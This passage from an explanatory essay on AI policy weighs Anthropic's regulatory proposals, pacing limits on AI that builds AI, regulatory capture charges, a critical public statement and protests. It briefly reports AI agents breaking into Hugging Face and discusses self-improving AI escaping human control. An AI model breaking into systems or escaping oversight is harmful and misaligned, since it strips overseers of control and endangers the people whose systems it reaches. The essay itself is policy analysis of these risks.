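4. Aligning models is only one defence among many, and resilience is the most neglected.
5. So resilience should become central.

The claim about speed is much stronger for a bank automating its lending than for someone attacking the bank. An attacker doesn't need to retrain staff or consult a compliance department. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within three days. Slow organisations are also slow to defend themselves. If a hospital takes five years to replace its old software, it gets the benefits of AI later and stays exposed to attacks in the meantime.

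Supporters can answer that slow defenders should start sooner, and that some defences depend on only a few organisations. For instance, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences without anyone else changing how they work. Such defences also help against open-weight models from developers not subject to Western law.

Anthropic largely agrees. In the second half of the framework, it recommends gene synthesis screening, early-warning systems for outbreaks, stockpiles of protective equipment, and replacing old software in critical infrastructure. It concedes that the resilience agenda for loss of control and automated research is "less developed". So resilience probably deserves far more money than it gets, especially in biology, but it can't yet replace controls inside the labs.

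### What Amodei wants Congress to pass

Amodei's June proposal would regulate frontier models like aircraft. The models would undergo technical testing for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block or reverse a release that failed to meet high standards. Either a government agency or licensed private bodies could run the tests, so the proposal draws on both the state-first position and regulatory markets. Amodei thought stricter measures might be needed if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

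His November outline goes further, mainly because it covers what happens before release. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the outline's five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| | June proposal | November outline | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report at least every six months | Also whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins | A report every three to six months |
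| Testing | Compulsory, in four areas | Compulsory, by agencies or licensed bodies | Tests by evaluators it chooses |
| Outside evaluators | At least one, with no financial ties to the company | Embedded, with employee-like access | METR's staff work inside the company |
| Power to block | Covers release | Covers release, training and internal use | No outsider has this power |
| AI that improves AI | Tested as a risk | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next | A 14-day wait |
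| Pacing | No limit | Blocks on models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities | Next pretraining delayed by at least six weeks |

Anthropic comes closest to following its own proposals on risk reports and embedded evaluators. Accenture might fail the June test of independence because Anthropic pays it and it is a major Anthropic customer, although METR might pass. Amodei says Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

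Lifland's group has estimated how much delay these measures would cause. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept the rule throughout. The six-week delay in pretraining, which received most of the press coverage, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that last figure is slightly too low. These are all medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the waiting rule matters more than the pretraining delay.

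Anthropic can fairly say that a long wait hurts it less if its rivals have to wait too, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. The company could immediately give its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to block a release, without any help from Congress.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The worry here is that Anthropic will help write rules that burden its competitors, or weak federal rules that displace stronger state ones. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, and argues that industry shouldn't shape its own regulatory system even if its leaders mean well.

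The details of the June proposal don't fit this charge well. Anthropic's framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so it would probably cover more of Anthropic's own products than California's law does. It would cover only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, which exempts most start-ups. Penalties would rise with global revenue. Karpf was writing in September, before Amodei proposed a speed limit several times longer than the one Anthropic has adopted.

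The charge is more convincing on pre-emption. In June Anthropic opposed pre-emption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that an Anthropic draft bill leaked in October would have displaced so much state law that it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing". By the end of November Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. The leaked text may only have been a bargaining position, or the criticism may have changed Anthropic's position.

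The risk of industry capture is a good reason for legislators to write the text themselves and publish who suggested what. It is only a weak argument for voluntary standards over legislation, because a company that can influence a legislature will find it even easier to influence rules it writes with its rivals.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The organisers report more than 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of using safety as a brand, quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's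 shares began trading the day after the statement's release, in an offering that raised more than $81 billion.

The signatories hold an unusual mixture of views on AI. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting AI to advance faster. Giansiracusa, who in June had seen little cause for concern over self-improvement, also signed. Signatories can think Anthropic contradicts its own warnings without believing those warnings, so the coalition is broad but doesn't share a policy.

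The charges vary in strength. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, most obviously by dropping the pause commitment. It announced that change and gave its reasons, so "quietly" is unfair there, but the word is fairer for the removal of cyber operations from the policy, which Anthropic did not explain. Amodei answers the charge of racing by saying that a race to the top means showing that responsible practices work, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. However, Anthropic has competed hard for the lead, and he accepts that leading speeds up the field.

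The conclusion depends on what "safe" means, because a company can be the most careful in its industry and still not be careful enough. The evidence is compatible with both being true of Anthropic. It shared the top grade in the AI Safety Index, but that grade was a C+. CA23 describes Anthropic's models as obviously better aligned than OpenAI's but still rejects the company's strategy.

### The demand to stop

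More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Coxon, the researcher who had resigned over safety, spoke to the protesters.

Amodei's view is closer to the protesters' than this scene suggests. He thinks it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI build its own successors without human intervention or understanding. But he regards self-improvement as a spectrum that already includes AI writing code to filter data, and he wants to set a limit partway along it. A total ban would forbid work that labs have done for years. A waiting period would allow that work but might let a lab approach the dangerous end in small steps.

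The case for stopping all frontier development is that tests and licences are little use if nobody knows how to control what the labs are building. Amodei's case against a pause depends partly on his belief that careful choices can make the risks "very small". In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Soares says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your rivals. But he is confident that anyone who does so must do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, calling a stop "infeasible" isn't enough, because the head of a leading lab has some influence over what is feasible.

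### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of this dispute is about facts that researchers could check. They could test the race to the top by recording when each lab adopted a practice and whether its rivals followed. They could also give government testers and private evaluators the same model and compare what each found. Kapoor and colleagues expect organisations to slow AI's effects, and over the next few years researchers will be able to see whether organisations slow attacks as well as adoption. Amodei and Lifland both want the risk to be very small, and disagree mainly about how long a slowdown would have to last to achieve that.

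Some disagreements that appear to be about values also depend on estimates. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, but that 10 million people would die because new medicines arrived later. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save 80 million lives on average, so it would be worth it. If it cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives on average, fewer than the 10 million lost.

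People could accept every number in that example and still disagree. One might think extinction is far worse than the deaths it would involve, because it would also end humanity's future. Another might care most about people who are ill now. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A third might object to the calculation itself, arguing that no company has the right to impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it.

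They might also differ over whose power they fear. Amodei warns in his June essay that AI may become too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. People who mainly fear an abusive government will want narrow blocking powers and private evaluators, while those who mainly fear unaccountable companies will accept a stronger regulator even if it makes mistakes.
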